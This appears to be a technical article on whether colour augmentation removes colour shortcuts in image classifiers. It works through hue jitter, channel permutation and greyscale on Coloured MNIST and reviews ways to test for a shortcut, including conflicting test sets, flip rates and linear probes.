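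The two kinds of invariance coincide if the irrelevant transformations form a normal subgroup of all the transformations involved, meaning that an irrelevant transformation followed by a relevant one always has the same effect as the relevant one followed by some irrelevant one. The rod example does not meet this condition, because the turn makes the earlier sideways shift vertical, and no sideways shift after the turn can reproduce that. Channel permutation does meet it when the relevant transformations are rotating, flipping or moving a picture. These change the positions of pixels while permutation changes only their channels, so the order makes no difference. The theorem is therefore of little concern for channel permutation when the label depends on shape and position.

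### Making colour slower to learn

Narrow-range colour jitter leaves much of the colour information in place, so invariance cannot fully explain any benefit it brings. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, propose that augmentation also changes which features a network learns first. In their illustration, a network learns to detect cows by the grass in the pictures. Blurring black-and-white versions of the pictures weakens the fine texture of the grass, so the grass contributes less to each weight update and the cow contributes relatively more. The network can then learn the cow even though some grass remains visible.

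A proof for a simplified task shows how augmentation can change which features a network learns. Each image consists of patches, one containing a useful feature and another containing strong random noise. Some useful features are common and others are rare. Without augmentation, the network learns the common features and memorises the noise in the remaining images. With an augmentation that makes all the useful features equally frequent, it learns all of them. The proof covers a two-layer network with a special activation function, a fixed training time and images with far more dimensions than there are training examples. More importantly for colour shortcuts, the noise in the proof is unrelated to the label, whereas a shortcut colour predicts the label.

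Shen and colleagues added a spurious feature to images and randomly moved it by up to two pixels in each pass through the training set. Test performance improved significantly, even though the feature remained in the images and all the other pixels stayed the same.

The variance formula that Li and colleagues used to explain early colour learning suggests how the same thing could happen with hue. Its numerator depends on the squared distance between the average red image and the average green image. If the hue of every digit in Coloured MNIST is shifted randomly by up to 72°, the average colour of the red digits moves from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.98, 0.29, 0.29), and the average colour of the green digits moves to about (0.29, 0.98, 0.29). The squared distance falls to 48% of what it was. The network can still recover the original colour from most of the shifted digits, but that colour accounts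 for a smaller share of the variance and should be slower to learn. Whether the delay is enough depends on the rest of the task. Because the labels in Coloured MNIST are noisy, a network that trains for long enough still gains by using the remaining colour information.

### The same recolouring with a different label

All of these explanations assume that a recoloured image keeps its label. In the strawberry study by Choi and colleagues, the label depends on the recolouring instead, and training minimises

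E[ H(f(x), 0) + H(f(s(x)), 1) ]

where s scrambles the channels and H is the error for a yes-or-no answer. Here the target changes within the orbit, from 0 for the natural colours to 1 for the scrambled ones. The best predictor therefore has to depend on colour.

Choi and colleagues also applied ordinary colour jitter during training, before scrambling the channels. Images that were jittered but not scrambled kept the label 0, so the network was trained to tolerate jitter while detecting scrambling.

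To find diseased fruit, Choi and colleagues measured how far the network's internal features for a new picture were from those of the nearest healthy examples. They scored the method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random anomalous fruit gets a higher anomaly score than a random healthy one. When ripe, unripe and partly hidden strawberries all counted as healthy, channel scrambling scored 0.80. Training the network to recognise rotated images scored 0.74, as did training it to recognise images with a pasted-in patch. A plain count of the colours in each picture scored 0.67, so the network had learned more than which colours were present. The advantage of scrambling depended on how varied the healthy fruit was. When only ripe strawberries counted as healthy, scrambling and rotation both scored about 0.92 to 0.93.

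## When does the shortcut survive?

Colour augmentation removes a colour shortcut completely only if the recoloured image contains no information about the original colour. Drawing the colour transformation uniformly from a whole group achieves this for images in the same orbit. The shortcut can survive if a developer rotates the hue too little, recolours too few images, or chooses an operation that cannot turn one class's colours into the other's. Small idealised cases show how much of it survives each of these choices. The percentages below are calculated from such cases unless a study is named.

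### How far the hue has to turn

In a simple example, half the digits are red (0°) and half are green (120°), all on a black background. Hue jitter shifts each digit's hue by a random angle between −w and w, where w is 360° times the hue setting. Some of the new hues could have come from only one of the two colours, so the original colour is certain. Others are equally likely to have come from either, so a guess is right half the time. If v is the share of digits with these ambiguous hues, the best colour-only rule identifies the original colour with accuracy 1 − v/2.

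- **Setting 0.1 (±36°):** Red digits end up between −36° and 36° and green ones between 84° and 156°. The ranges don't overlap, so the accuracy is 100%.
- **Setting 0.2 (±72°):** As in the earlier SimCLR example, a sixth of each range overlaps (48° to 72°), so the accuracy is 11/12, or 92%.
- **Setting 0.4 (±144°):** The ranges now meet on both sides of the colour circle and share three quarters of their width. The accuracy is 62.5%.
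- **Setting 0.5 (±180°):** Every hue is equally likely for both colours, so the accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

The same reasoning works for any two hues d degrees apart, with d at most 180. The accuracy is

- 1, if w is at most d/2
- 1/2 + d/(4w), if w is between d/2 and 180 − d/2
- 90/w, if w is larger than that

| Colours | Distance | Setting 0.1 | Setting 0.2 | Setting 0.4 | Setting 0.5 |
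|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 30° | 71% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Red and yellow | 60° | 92% | 71% | 60% | 50% |
| Red and green | 120° | 100% | 92% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Red and cyan | 180° | 100% | 100% | 62.5% | 50% |

Narrow jitter can therefore do a lot against a slight colour cast and nothing against a red-green shortcut.

A setting of 0.2 would not help on the reversed test set of Coloured MNIST. The original colour is still identifiable for five sixths of the training digits, and for those digits colour predicts the label better than shape does (85% against 75%). The most accurate rule therefore uses colour for them and shape only for hues in the overlap. The test digits are plain red and plain green, which are both outside the overlap, so a classifier that learned this rule would classify them by colour and score 10%.

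At a setting of 0.4, plain red and plain green are both in the overlap, so an ideal classifier would judge them by shape and score 75%. It would still use colour for hues around cyan and magenta, because jitter can produce each of those hues from only one of the two original colours. The switch from colour to shape for plain red and green happens at a setting of 1/3, the lowest at which jitter can turn red into green. A real network is unlikely to switch rules so abruptly, so these scores are limits rather than forecasts.

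With SimCLR's full recipe, which leaves some images unjittered and turns others grey, hue would reveal the original colour of about 69% of these digits.

### How often the recolouring has to run

Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images, and the program applies a uniform channel permutation to half of them. A colour-only rule is right for 90% of the untouched half and 50% of the permuted half, so it scores 70% overall. In general, if the program permutes a share p of the images and the link has strength r, the rule scores

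(1 − p) × r + p × 1/2

Only p = 1 brings this down to 50%. Albumentations' ChannelShuffle and torchvision's RandomPhotometricDistort use p = 1/2 by default, so they leave much of the link between colour and class in place at that setting.

Weakening the link between colour and label may be enough to change the classifier's answers, depending on how well the other features predict the label. In Coloured MNIST, colour matches 85% of the combined training labels. Permuting half of the images lowers the match to 71% among digits that are red or green afterwards. Shape matches 75%, so the most accurate rule now uses shape. Permuting more than 37.5% of the images is enough to cause this switch. Colour still affects the ideal classifier's confidence, though. With half of the images permuted, that classifier would give label 1 a probability of 88% for a red 7 but only 55% for a green 7, so a small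 error in training could lead to the wrong answer for the green 7.

The strength of the link had a similar effect in experiments that used texture instead of colour. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew handwritten digits with textured strokes and varied how often the texture matched the digit. They trained only a simple classifier on top of ten kinds of fixed image features, most of them from pretrained networks. When texture and digit indicated different classes, average accuracy was 0.5% if texture had always matched in training, 38% if it had matched in three quarters of the images, and 59% if it had matched only by chance. Breaking the link in just a quarter of the training images therefore gave most of the improvement.

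Making the texture harder to see helped much less. When Park and colleagues degraded the training images but let the texture predict every label, accuracy on conflicting images was only 3.8%. This suggests that narrow jitter may also fail, because it too changes how a cue looks without breaking its link to the label. Visibility did have some effect in a second benchmark, where they laid textures over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With texture still predicting every label, accuracy on conflicting images was 28% under the faintest overlay and 8% under the strongest. That fits Shen and colleagues' proposal that weakening a feature makes it slower to learn, although classifiers still relied mainly on the texture even when it was faint.

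### Which colours each operation can merge

The shortcut survives if the operation cannot turn one class's colours into the other's, even with a uniform draw on every image. In the table below, "yes" means the operation can make the two kinds of image indistinguishable by colour, and "hue rotation" means a hue setting of 0.5.

| Two kinds of image | Channel permutation | Hue rotation |
|---|---|---|
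| Red digit or green digit, both on black | yes | yes |
| Red digit or yellow digit, both on black | no | yes |
| Red digit on green, or green digit on red | yes | no |
| Pale red digit or vivid red digit | no | no |
| Dark red digit or bright red digit | no | no |
| Orange post against green, or orange post against blue | no | no |

A network could still tell pure red from pure yellow under channel permutation by counting full channels, because red (255, 0, 0) always has one and yellow (255, 255, 0) always has two. More generally, permutation doesn't change the distance from a pixel's hue to the nearest of red, green and blue, which is 0° for red and 60° for yellow.

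If one class has red digits on green backgrounds and the other has green digits on red backgrounds, the hue angle from digit to background is +120° in the first class and −120° in the second. Rotating all the hues together preserves both angles, so a network could still separate the classes by their sign. Swapping the red and green channels converts one kind of image into the other. Combining full hue rotation with channel permutation would remove the colour difference between these classes, and between the red and yellow digits, but would preserve the size of the angle between two colours in the same image.

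A shortcut based on saturation or brightness survives channel permutation and hue rotation, because both leave saturation and value unchanged. Removing it requires the saturation and brightness steps of colour jitter, and even those may not remove it completely. For example, if dark digits have a value of 100 and bright ones 200, the best rule still tells them apart 94% of the time after brightness jitter with a setting of 0.4. This falls to 78% at 0.8 and 75% at 1. Without clipping, settings above 1 would not reduce it further, because half of the bright digits would still end up brighter than any dark digit could. Hue does not have this problem because it is circular, so random rotation over the full circle gives every starting hue the same distribution.

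Digits on black are an easy case for colour augmentation because black has no hue, so it doesn't reveal how the program recoloured the image. But photographs often contain something whose usual colour is known. Suppose every picture in a training set includes the same orange post, with RGB values of (200, 100, 50), and one class has green backgrounds while the other has blue. Each of the six channel orders gives the post a different colour, so a network could use the post to work out which order the program applied, and from that the background's original colour. The post would reveal the angle of a hue rotation in the same way.

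This is consistent with the orbit argument because the two kinds of picture are in different orbits. A network can therefore give every recoloured version of a picture the same answer and still base that answer on colour. Recognising an unnatural recolouring is also close to the task that Choi and colleagues set their strawberry network. It is unclear whether a classifier would learn such an indirect rule, and it would probably use an easier feature if the images contained one.

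A developer therefore needs to know how the classes differ in colour before choosing an operation. Ilse and colleagues make this choice using a classifier trained to recognise where each image came from.

### Why greyscale can leave red and green apart

Greyscale conversion removes hue and saturation, including the relations between colours that permutation and hue rotation preserve. But it keeps luma, which is about 76 out of 255 for pure red and 150 for pure green. A network can therefore still tell from a grey digit's brightness whether it was originally red or green, and use that as a shortcut.

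Permuting the channels before the greyscale conversion can fix this. Each digit then has an equal chance of becoming red, green or blue, so its luma doesn't depend on its original colour. Permuting them after the conversion has no effect, because the three channels are already equal. Brightness jitter before the conversion may not help. With a setting of 0.4, the red digits always have lower lumas (46 to 76) than the green digits (90 to 150), because clipping stops pure red from getting any brighter.

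*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026), a study of what image networks represent internally, handles hue with greyscale conversion and simple brightness cues with histogram equalisation. Equalisation spreads an image's grey levels over the available range according to their rank, so a flat digit on black would come out the same whether its luma had been 76 or 150. The study also tested this preprocessing on pictures of objects in the wrong colours. A simple classifier trained on the networks' internal features identified those colours little better than always naming the most common one, so little of the surface colour survived as lightness, at least on those pictures.

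### What else is in the images

When augmentation makes colour useless, the network needs another feature that predicts the label. If there is none, its accuracy on new images falls to chance, although a large network may still memorise the training set. In Park and colleagues' tests on textured digits, breaking the link between texture and label helped most when a simple classifier could identify the digit's shape from the fixed features.

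Pretraining can supply features other than colour. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compares two copies of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on photographs of dogs and cats in which the animal's colour was linked to the label. The copy that started from random weights relied more on colour, while the copy pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes dogs and cats, relied more on the animal. The comparison did not involve colour augmentation, but it suggests that a pretrained network already has other features to use when augmentation makes colour unreliable.

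Augmentation also adds little when the training images of every class already vary widely in hue. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tested this on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. He trained classifiers on the original photographs and tested them on copies with inverted hues. Instead of colour jitter, he used a separate network trained to recolour each photograph. Adding the recoloured versions to the training data gave lower accuracy than the baselines, which did not use them. Selecting the versions that were hardest for the classifier and training on those gave a marginal improvement.

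The same approach made a large difference when colour was linked to the label. In one of Robey's tests on MNIST, the training digits from 0 to 4 had blue backgrounds and those from 5 to 9 had red ones, while every test digit had a red background. A classifier trained in the ordinary way scored nearly 50%, because it got almost all the digits from 0 to 4 wrong. A classifier trained with learned recolourings scored close to 98%.

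The contrast makes sense because house numbers come in many colours whatever the digit, so a network trained on SVHN would gain little from learning a colour shortcut. Variety alone would not prevent one, though. If one class ranged from red to yellow and another from green to blue, the dataset would contain many hues, but colour would still strongly predict the class. The results also come from small models. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in the earlier paper on this method, *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, describe the classifier for both datasets as having two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

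### When another shortcut takes over

The feature that replaces colour may itself be a shortcut. In a picture of a cow on grass, permuting the channels can turn the grass purple, but the grass texture stays the same and still predicts "cow".

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied this kind of substitution with UrbanCars, a dataset they built with two shortcuts. Each image shows a car on a background with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a pickup truck. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car type in 95% of the images. In the test set, neither is correlated with the car type.

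They measured reliance on each shortcut as the drop in accuracy when only that cue was misleading. The table gives this drop in percentage points for four of their training methods. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, AugMix blends several altered copies of an image, and CF+F augmentation is designed to target shortcut cues directly.

| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object |
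|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 |
| AugMix | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| CF+F augmentation | 16.0 | none |

CutMix more than halved the fall in accuracy from a misleading object but nearly tripled the fall from a misleading background. AugMix and CF+F augmentation also reduced one fall and increased the other, but the increase was only about one point for each method. Methods that used labels for only one of the shortcuts had larger trade-offs. With background labels, Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups of images that the network gets wrong, cut the fall from a misleading background to 4.2 points, but the fall from a misleading object rose to 26.9.

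Their comparison shows that a developer can't assume the network will switch to the intended feature. It did not include colour jitter or channel permutation, so it doesn't show that removing colour increases reliance on texture or background. They reduced both shortcuts together, with falls of 2.1 and 2.7 points, by augmenting backgrounds and objects separately and training a different final layer for each type of augmentation.

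### Adding augmentation late

A developer who discovers a colour shortcut only after training a classifier may continue training it with colour augmentation. The orbit argument still applies, because the best predictor on recoloured images does not depend on the starting weights. But a network that already relies on colour may have poor shape features, and further training may not improve them enough.

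Park and colleagues tested the opposite order, training networks first without a reliable shortcut and then with one. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs whose texture overlays matched the class only by chance, then on images where texture was highly predictive of the class. Before the second stage, average accuracy on conflicting images was 30.5%, and the networks predicted the class indicated by the texture for 7% of them. After one pass through the new training set, accuracy was 4.7%, and the networks predicted the texture's class for 83% of conflicting images. After 48 passes, they did so for all of them.

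The loss was slower in an experiment with textured digits. After one pass of biased training, a small convolutional network that had first trained with a weak texture link still classified 63% of conflicting images correctly, and a small attention-based network classified 95% correctly. Even so, the colour shortcut is likely to return if a developer trains with colour augmentation and then fine-tunes without it on data that still contains the shortcut.

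Networks tend to learn colour early and shape more slowly, so returning to a colour shortcut is probably easier than abandoning it. Late augmentation may therefore take longer to erase a learned shortcut than the network would take to return to it.

Robotics experiments provide some evidence that late augmentation can change how a model uses colour. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In one task, the arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. One of the models, SmolVLA, succeeded in 78.8% of trials after fine-tuning without augmentation. With augmentation that included hue shifts of up to 180° in either direction, it succeeded in at most 48.8%. When they removed the hue shifts but kept the wide changes in saturation and brightness, it succeeded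 in 95.0%. Only the hue shifts stopped the models from using hue, as one would expect from the formulas for colour jitter.

The fine-tuned models lost more colour information than hue rotation removes. A full hue rotation preserves the direction around the hue circle from the blue ball to the red one, so a model could in principle still have identified the red ball by comparing the two. The models evidently did not learn to do this reliably, so a relation between colours that survives augmentation may be too hard for a network to use in practice.

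Colour was the right cue in this task, and fine-tuning did not remove a colour shortcut that the pretrained models had already learned. The experiment shows that a few hundred demonstrations and 100,000 training steps can make a pretrained model largely disregard hue. It does not show whether a classifier that relied on colour throughout training would recover equally good features for shape.

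## How can you tell whether the shortcut is gone?

Ordinary test accuracy can't show whether the shortcut is gone, because a test set from the same source as the training set has the same link between colour and label. Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images that combined one of four shapes with one of four textures. After ordinary training, a small convolutional network scored 89% on images with the training-set link between shape and texture. A copy that first trained on randomly textured shapes scored 88%. When shape and texture disagreed, the first network scored 6% and the second scored 81%.

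### Aligned and conflicting images

The most direct test is to compare accuracy on aligned images (A) with accuracy on conflicting images (C). If a classifier ignores colour and the two sets are otherwise alike, A and C should be about equal. On Coloured MNIST, a classifier that uses only shape, and uses it perfectly, scores 75% on both sets, while one that uses only colour scores 100% on aligned images and 0% on conflicting ones.

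If a share q of the test images is aligned, overall accuracy is

qA + (1 − q)C

The reversed test set of Coloured MNIST has q = 0.1, so its score depends mostly on C. The score is easy to misread on its own, because a classifier that guesses gets 50%, and so does one with A = 95% and C = 45%, which still relies heavily on colour. A score above 75% is a warning sign, because shape alone can't reach it. The classifier has probably learned to use the reversed link between colour and label, which would score 90%.

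With more than two classes, it also helps to count how often the classifier picks the class that the colour indicates. Park and colleagues did this for texture. Their ordinary network picked the texture's class for 88% of conflicting images, so the shortcut accounted for nearly all of its errors. If the errors had been spread over the other classes, the images might just have been hard to recognise. This check doesn't work with two classes, because the only wrong answer for a conflicting image is the colour's class.

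Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and colour. It can reveal a failure on green 7s that the average over all conflicting images hides. However, the rarest groups are often too small to measure precisely. If a group has 20 images and the true accuracy is 70%, the measured accuracy could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Taking the lowest of several such noisy figures also makes the classifier look worse than it is.

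### Accuracy as the hue turns

Photographs rarely come sorted by whether their colours fit or contradict the shortcut. A developer can instead rotate the hue of every test image by a fixed angle, measure accuracy, and repeat for other angles around the colour circle. If the network ignores hue, its accuracy will be the same at every angle.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) did this in *The Shape of Events* for nine versions of ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs. They used ten angles, from 0° to 324° in steps of 36°. Several of the networks were "students", which learned partly or wholly from the outputs of another network, the teacher. The event teacher had trained on recordings from a camera that registers only changes in brightness.

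The hue column below averages the nine turned versions and leaves out the original image, which Kihara and colleagues include in their published averages. They give the hue results for the last three networks only as curves. "Kept" means accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original colours.

| Training | Original | Hue turned | Kept | Greyscale | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 60.5% | 82% | 62.5% | 85% |
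| Event teacher and true labels | 69.7% | 64.9% | 93% | 64.6% | 93% |
| Event teacher only | 53.5% | 52.3% | 98% | 52.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial (images altered to cause errors) | 66.0% | 48.9% | 74% | 49.5% | 75% |
| Random noise added | 74.4% | 61.3% | 82% | 63.3% | 85% |
| Photographs and restyled copies | 72.2% | 61.2% | 85% | 62.5% | 87% |
| Colour teacher | 74.7% | – | – | 63.0% | 84% |
| Greyscale teacher | 74.6% | – | – | 69.5% | 93% |
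| Black-and-white teacher | 64.8% | – | – | 56.2% | 87% |

The network that learned only from the event teacher has the flattest curve, but it is less accurate on recoloured images than the ordinary network. A flat curve is therefore not enough, since a network that gave every image the same label would have a perfectly flat one. The network that learned from both the event teacher and the true labels is a better result. Its accuracy is more than four points higher than the ordinary network's when the hue is turned, though about four points lower on the original colours.

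A network can prefer shape and still depend on hue, so a test of shape preference can't replace the hue test. Kihara and colleagues also showed the networks images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. Adversarial training gave the strongest preference for shape (57% of decisions, against 21% for ordinary training) but the largest drop in performance when the hue was rotated. Training on restyled copies of the images doubled the preference for shape but barely changed the response to hue.

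Averaging accuracy over hue angles can also hide a problem, since the ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply at some angles and less at others. Even if accuracy is the same at every angle, the network may still rely on shortcuts that hue rotation leaves intact, such as those based on saturation.

A falling curve does not prove that there is a shortcut. ImageNet includes fruit and birds, which colour helps to identify. Rotating the hue also changes luma, so some of the drop may come from altered light and dark patterns. None of the nine training recipes lists a separate colour jitter step, so the comparison shows how the measure works but not the effect of jitter.

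### Accuracy in greyscale

Greyscale conversion tests how much a network relies on colour by removing hue and saturation. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this reliance from preference, which a conflict test measures by showing which cue the network follows when two cues disagree. A network may follow colour in a conflict test and still classify greyscale images well.

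Dividing greyscale accuracy by original accuracy makes tasks with few classes look too good, because guessing already scores well on them. When comparing datasets, Burgert and colleagues correct for this with

(greyscale accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

If a two-class network's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, it keeps 78% of its original accuracy but only 50% of its advantage over guessing.

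The choice of test images matters too. In one of their experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale, against 85% for the ordinary ResNet-34 above. They mostly chose images that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence, which probably made the drop in accuracy smaller. The two experiments also used different classes.

Testing on greyscale images can make a network look more robust than it is, because a colour shortcut may survive as a rule based on brightness. It can also make a network look more dependent on colour than it is, because grey images are unfamiliar. In Coloured MNIST, the blue channel is always empty during training, so a grey digit contains blue values that were absent from the training data. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the operations they use to remove a feature may also introduce artefacts that affect a network for unrelated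 reasons.

They also test with channel permutation, which they describe as leaving intensity unchanged, although it does change luma.

### Testing with the training transformation

A network usually handles the alterations it saw in training better than others. In the table, the student of the greyscale teacher has the highest accuracy on greyscale images, almost five points above the student that learned from the event teacher and the true labels. But part of its training used grey images, and it was no more robust than the event student when the hue was rotated.

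The same problem affects a test in *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022), which compared standard colour jitter with a method that imitates changes in the colour of daylight and lamps. On flower photographs, switching to greyscale reduced the accuracy of the network pretrained with standard jitter from 92.7% to 89.5%, and that of the other network from 89.0% to 21.4%. The gap is large enough to show a real difference in the networks' use of colour. But the standard recipe included random greyscale, so the 3.2-point loss probably understates how much accuracy that network would lose under an unfamiliar colour change.

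Their lighting test favoured the other network because they re-lit the test images with the same method they had used to train it. That network's accuracy barely changed. This confirms that training made it invariant to this kind of re-lighting, which was one of their aims, but does not show that it is robust to other changes.

### The share of predictions that change

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. If recolouring 100 images turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy does not move, but 20% of the predictions have changed. The flip rate counts these changes:

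(1/n) Σ_i 1[ f(g x_i) ≠ f(x_i) ]

The bracket equals 1 if recolouring image i changes the predicted class and 0 otherwise. A classifier that should ignore colour would ideally have a flip rate of zero. The calculation needs no labels, so it also works on unlabelled images from where the classifier will be used. The flip rate doesn't measure accuracy, and a classifier that always predicts the same class also scores zero.

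Some systems give different answers when shown the same image twice, so their flip rate should be compared with the rate for repeated, unchanged images. Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, tested models that answer written questions about images. They rendered chest X-rays in grey and in five colour schemes, and told the models to ignore the colours. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least one colour scheme changed the majority answer on 29 of 64 X-rays. Repeating the question with the grey image changed it on about four.

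The flip rate also misses changes in confidence. The previous section described an ideal classifier that gives label 1 a probability of 88% for a red 7 and 55% for a green 7. The predicted label is the same, so the flip rate is zero, yet colour clearly affects the output. Vohra and colleagues use a measure that detects this:

H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k)

Here p_k is the set of answer probabilities under colouring k, p̄ is their average over the K colourings, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is zero only if every colouring gives the same probabilities. For the two 7s it is about 0.10 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

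Recolouring one object instead of the whole image makes the test more specific. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports a small test in which recolouring only the leaves in photographs of maples and oaks changed several of a ResNet-50's predictions. In one picture of a maple, the prediction stayed the same and the probability of "maple" rose only from 14.6% to 15.7%. Autumn colour helps to identify maples, so the changed predictions show that the network uses colour but not that it uses a shortcut.

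### Colour-selective neurons

The remaining measures look at the network's internal features. The colour selectivity index compares a neuron's activation on colour images with its activation on grey versions of them. Zini and colleagues give the formula as

α = 1 − Σ_j w′_j / Σ_j w_j

A neuron's colour selectivity, α, is 1 − Σw′_j / Σw_j, summed over the N image patches that activate the neuron most. Here w_j is its activation on patch j in colour and w′_j is its activation on the same patch in grey, both divided by its highest activation on any patch. If the activations add up to 8 in colour and 5 in grey, α is 0.375. Zini and colleagues call a neuron highly colour-selective if α is above 0.25 and basically colour-blind if it is below 0.1. They compare training methods by counting the colour-selective neurons in the last layer. A lower count suggests that the network uses colour less.

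The index can miss colour information that is spread across neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is 1.00 for red, 0.92 for green and 0.96 for grey, and another's is 0.92, 1.00 and 0.96. Each has an α of 0.04 on its preferred colour, so both count as colour-blind. But subtracting one activation from the other separates red from green perfectly.

A high index can be misleading too, because a neuron that responds equally to any vivid colour would score highly but couldn't support a rule that separates red from green. Papers also use similar names for different quantities. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines colour selectivity as an angle in colour space, and *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) measures selectivity for particular colour labels, so the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.1 don't apply to either measure.

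### Reading colour from the features

A linear probe can detect colour information that is spread over many neurons. The developer freezes the network, records its features for a set of images and trains a linear classifier to predict each image's colour from those features. If the probe does no better than always naming the most common colour, the features contain no colour information that a linear rule can use, though a more complex rule might still find some.

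The probe needs images in which colour is independent of the label. If red goes with label 1 in 90% of the images, a probe can predict colour with 90% accuracy by reading the label from the shape.

Colour can be readable from the features but unused in the answer. Suppose a network has two features, s for shape and c for colour, and its output is

1 × s + 0 × c

A probe can read colour perfectly from a feature c even if changing c never changes the classifier's output. Real networks can come close to this. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes that retraining only the final layer does not make a misleading attribute harder to read from the features. The retraining instead changes how much that attribute contributes to the prediction.

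A network can also encode shape without using it to classify images. In a coloured-digit experiment in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), some networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, yet a probe could still identify the digit from their features with close to the best possible accuracy. Only a behavioural test can therefore show whether a network uses a piece of information, because a probe just shows that the information is available. Colour that a probe can detect still matters if someone plans to fine-tune the network, because the new final layer could start using it.

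### Choosing settings without leaking the answer

Developers usually train several networks with different settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out training data (validation accuracy). When the data contain a colour shortcut, this favours networks that use it. On Coloured MNIST, ignoring colour lowers the highest validation accuracy a network can reach, so a fall in accuracy can be a sign that the shortcut is gone. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) reports that networks with higher validation accuracy on this task did worse when the link between colour and label changed.

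Choosing the network that scores best on the reversed test set avoids this problem but leaks test information, because the final score then comes from the same kind of data that guided the choice. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that earlier work on most such methods selected networks only this way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, do not consider this a valid way to compare methods. When they selected networks on held-out training data instead, every method they tested scored about 10% on the reversed set.

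Some researchers have used no augmentation on Coloured MNIST because anyone who knows how the task was built already knows which cue to remove. A good score after channel permutation therefore doesn't show that the method could have discovered the shortcut. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) proposes a rule for choosing networks without the test set, which consistently picked better networks on Coloured MNIST than held-out accuracy did.

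### A minimal test

Average accuracy can hide classes that need colour. If nine classes gain two points each and lemons lose 18, the average doesn't change. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found that the role of spurious features varied greatly between classes, helping some and hurting others. A reasonable minimum is therefore to test each class separately and include some for which colour is informative:

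1. Train two sets of networks that differ only in colour augmentation, with at least three random starts each. Choose the settings on images that play no part in the final test, including some conflicting ones.
2. Measure accuracy on aligned and conflicting images for every class.
3. Recolour the test images with an operation that training did not use. After channel permutation, this could be a hue turn of 60°, and after full hue rotation, a swap of two channels. Report accuracy and the flip rate, for the worst colouring as well as the average.
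4. Include two classes that colour helps to separate, such as lemons and limes, in both training and testing. Test them in their natural colours and in greyscale.

Lemons and limes serve as a control. The network trained without augmentation should separate them better in colour than in greyscale. If it doesn't, they probably differ in some other way, such as shape or lightness, and the developer needs a different pair. If the augmented network confuses them in their natural colours and the other network does not, the augmentation has removed useful colour information along with any shortcut.

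## How well do they work in controlled experiments?

On Coloured MNIST, the best possible accuracy without using colour is 75%. Ilse and colleagues came within a percentage point of this in 2021 by training a network on digits with random hues and small random shifts in position. They used an automatic procedure to choose these two augmentations from a list of ten.

### Choosing augmentations with a domain classifier

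A domain is a set of images that arose in the same circumstances, such as photographs from one camera. Coloured MNIST has two training domains, which differ in how often colour matches the label. The selection procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the images from all the training domains into a training part and a validation part.
2. Train a classifier to recognise which domain an image came from, with one augmentation applied to the training part, and measure its accuracy on the validation part. Repeat this for every augmentation on the list, with five random starts each.
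3. Keep the augmentation that gives the lowest domain accuracy, and any other whose accuracy is within the standard error of the lowest.

The reasoning is that an augmentation that hides the domain also hides the features that vary with it, and those features may be falsely linked to the label. The list of augmentations included rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, vertical and horizontal flips, and the four steps of colour jitter, but not channel permutation. The hue setting was 0.5, which covers the full hue circle.

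The procedure selected random rotation on a version of MNIST whose domains differ in the angle of the digits. Rotation cut domain accuracy to 65%, while the other nine augmentations left it between 89% and 99%. Training with rotation then raised average accuracy on unseen angles from 85.7% to 95.9%. When Ilse and colleagues varied the range of rotation, domain accuracy was 93% with turns of up to 15° in either direction and 52% with the full circle. Since hue is also an angle, a developer could choose the hue range in the same way, but Ilse and colleagues reported this test only for rotating the digits.

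### A weak signal on Coloured MNIST

On Coloured MNIST, domain accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.4% under every augmentation, and guessing gives 50%. The construction of the task explains why. Both domains contain about equal numbers of red and green digits, so colour alone does not identify the domain. A classifier has to check whether the colour agrees with the digit, which happens in 65% of images in the first domain and 70% in the second. The best rule is to answer "second domain" when they agree and "first domain" when they don't, and its accuracy is

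1/2 × 0.70 + 1/2 × 0.35 = 52.5%

Even a perfect domain classifier would therefore beat guessing by only 2.5 points.

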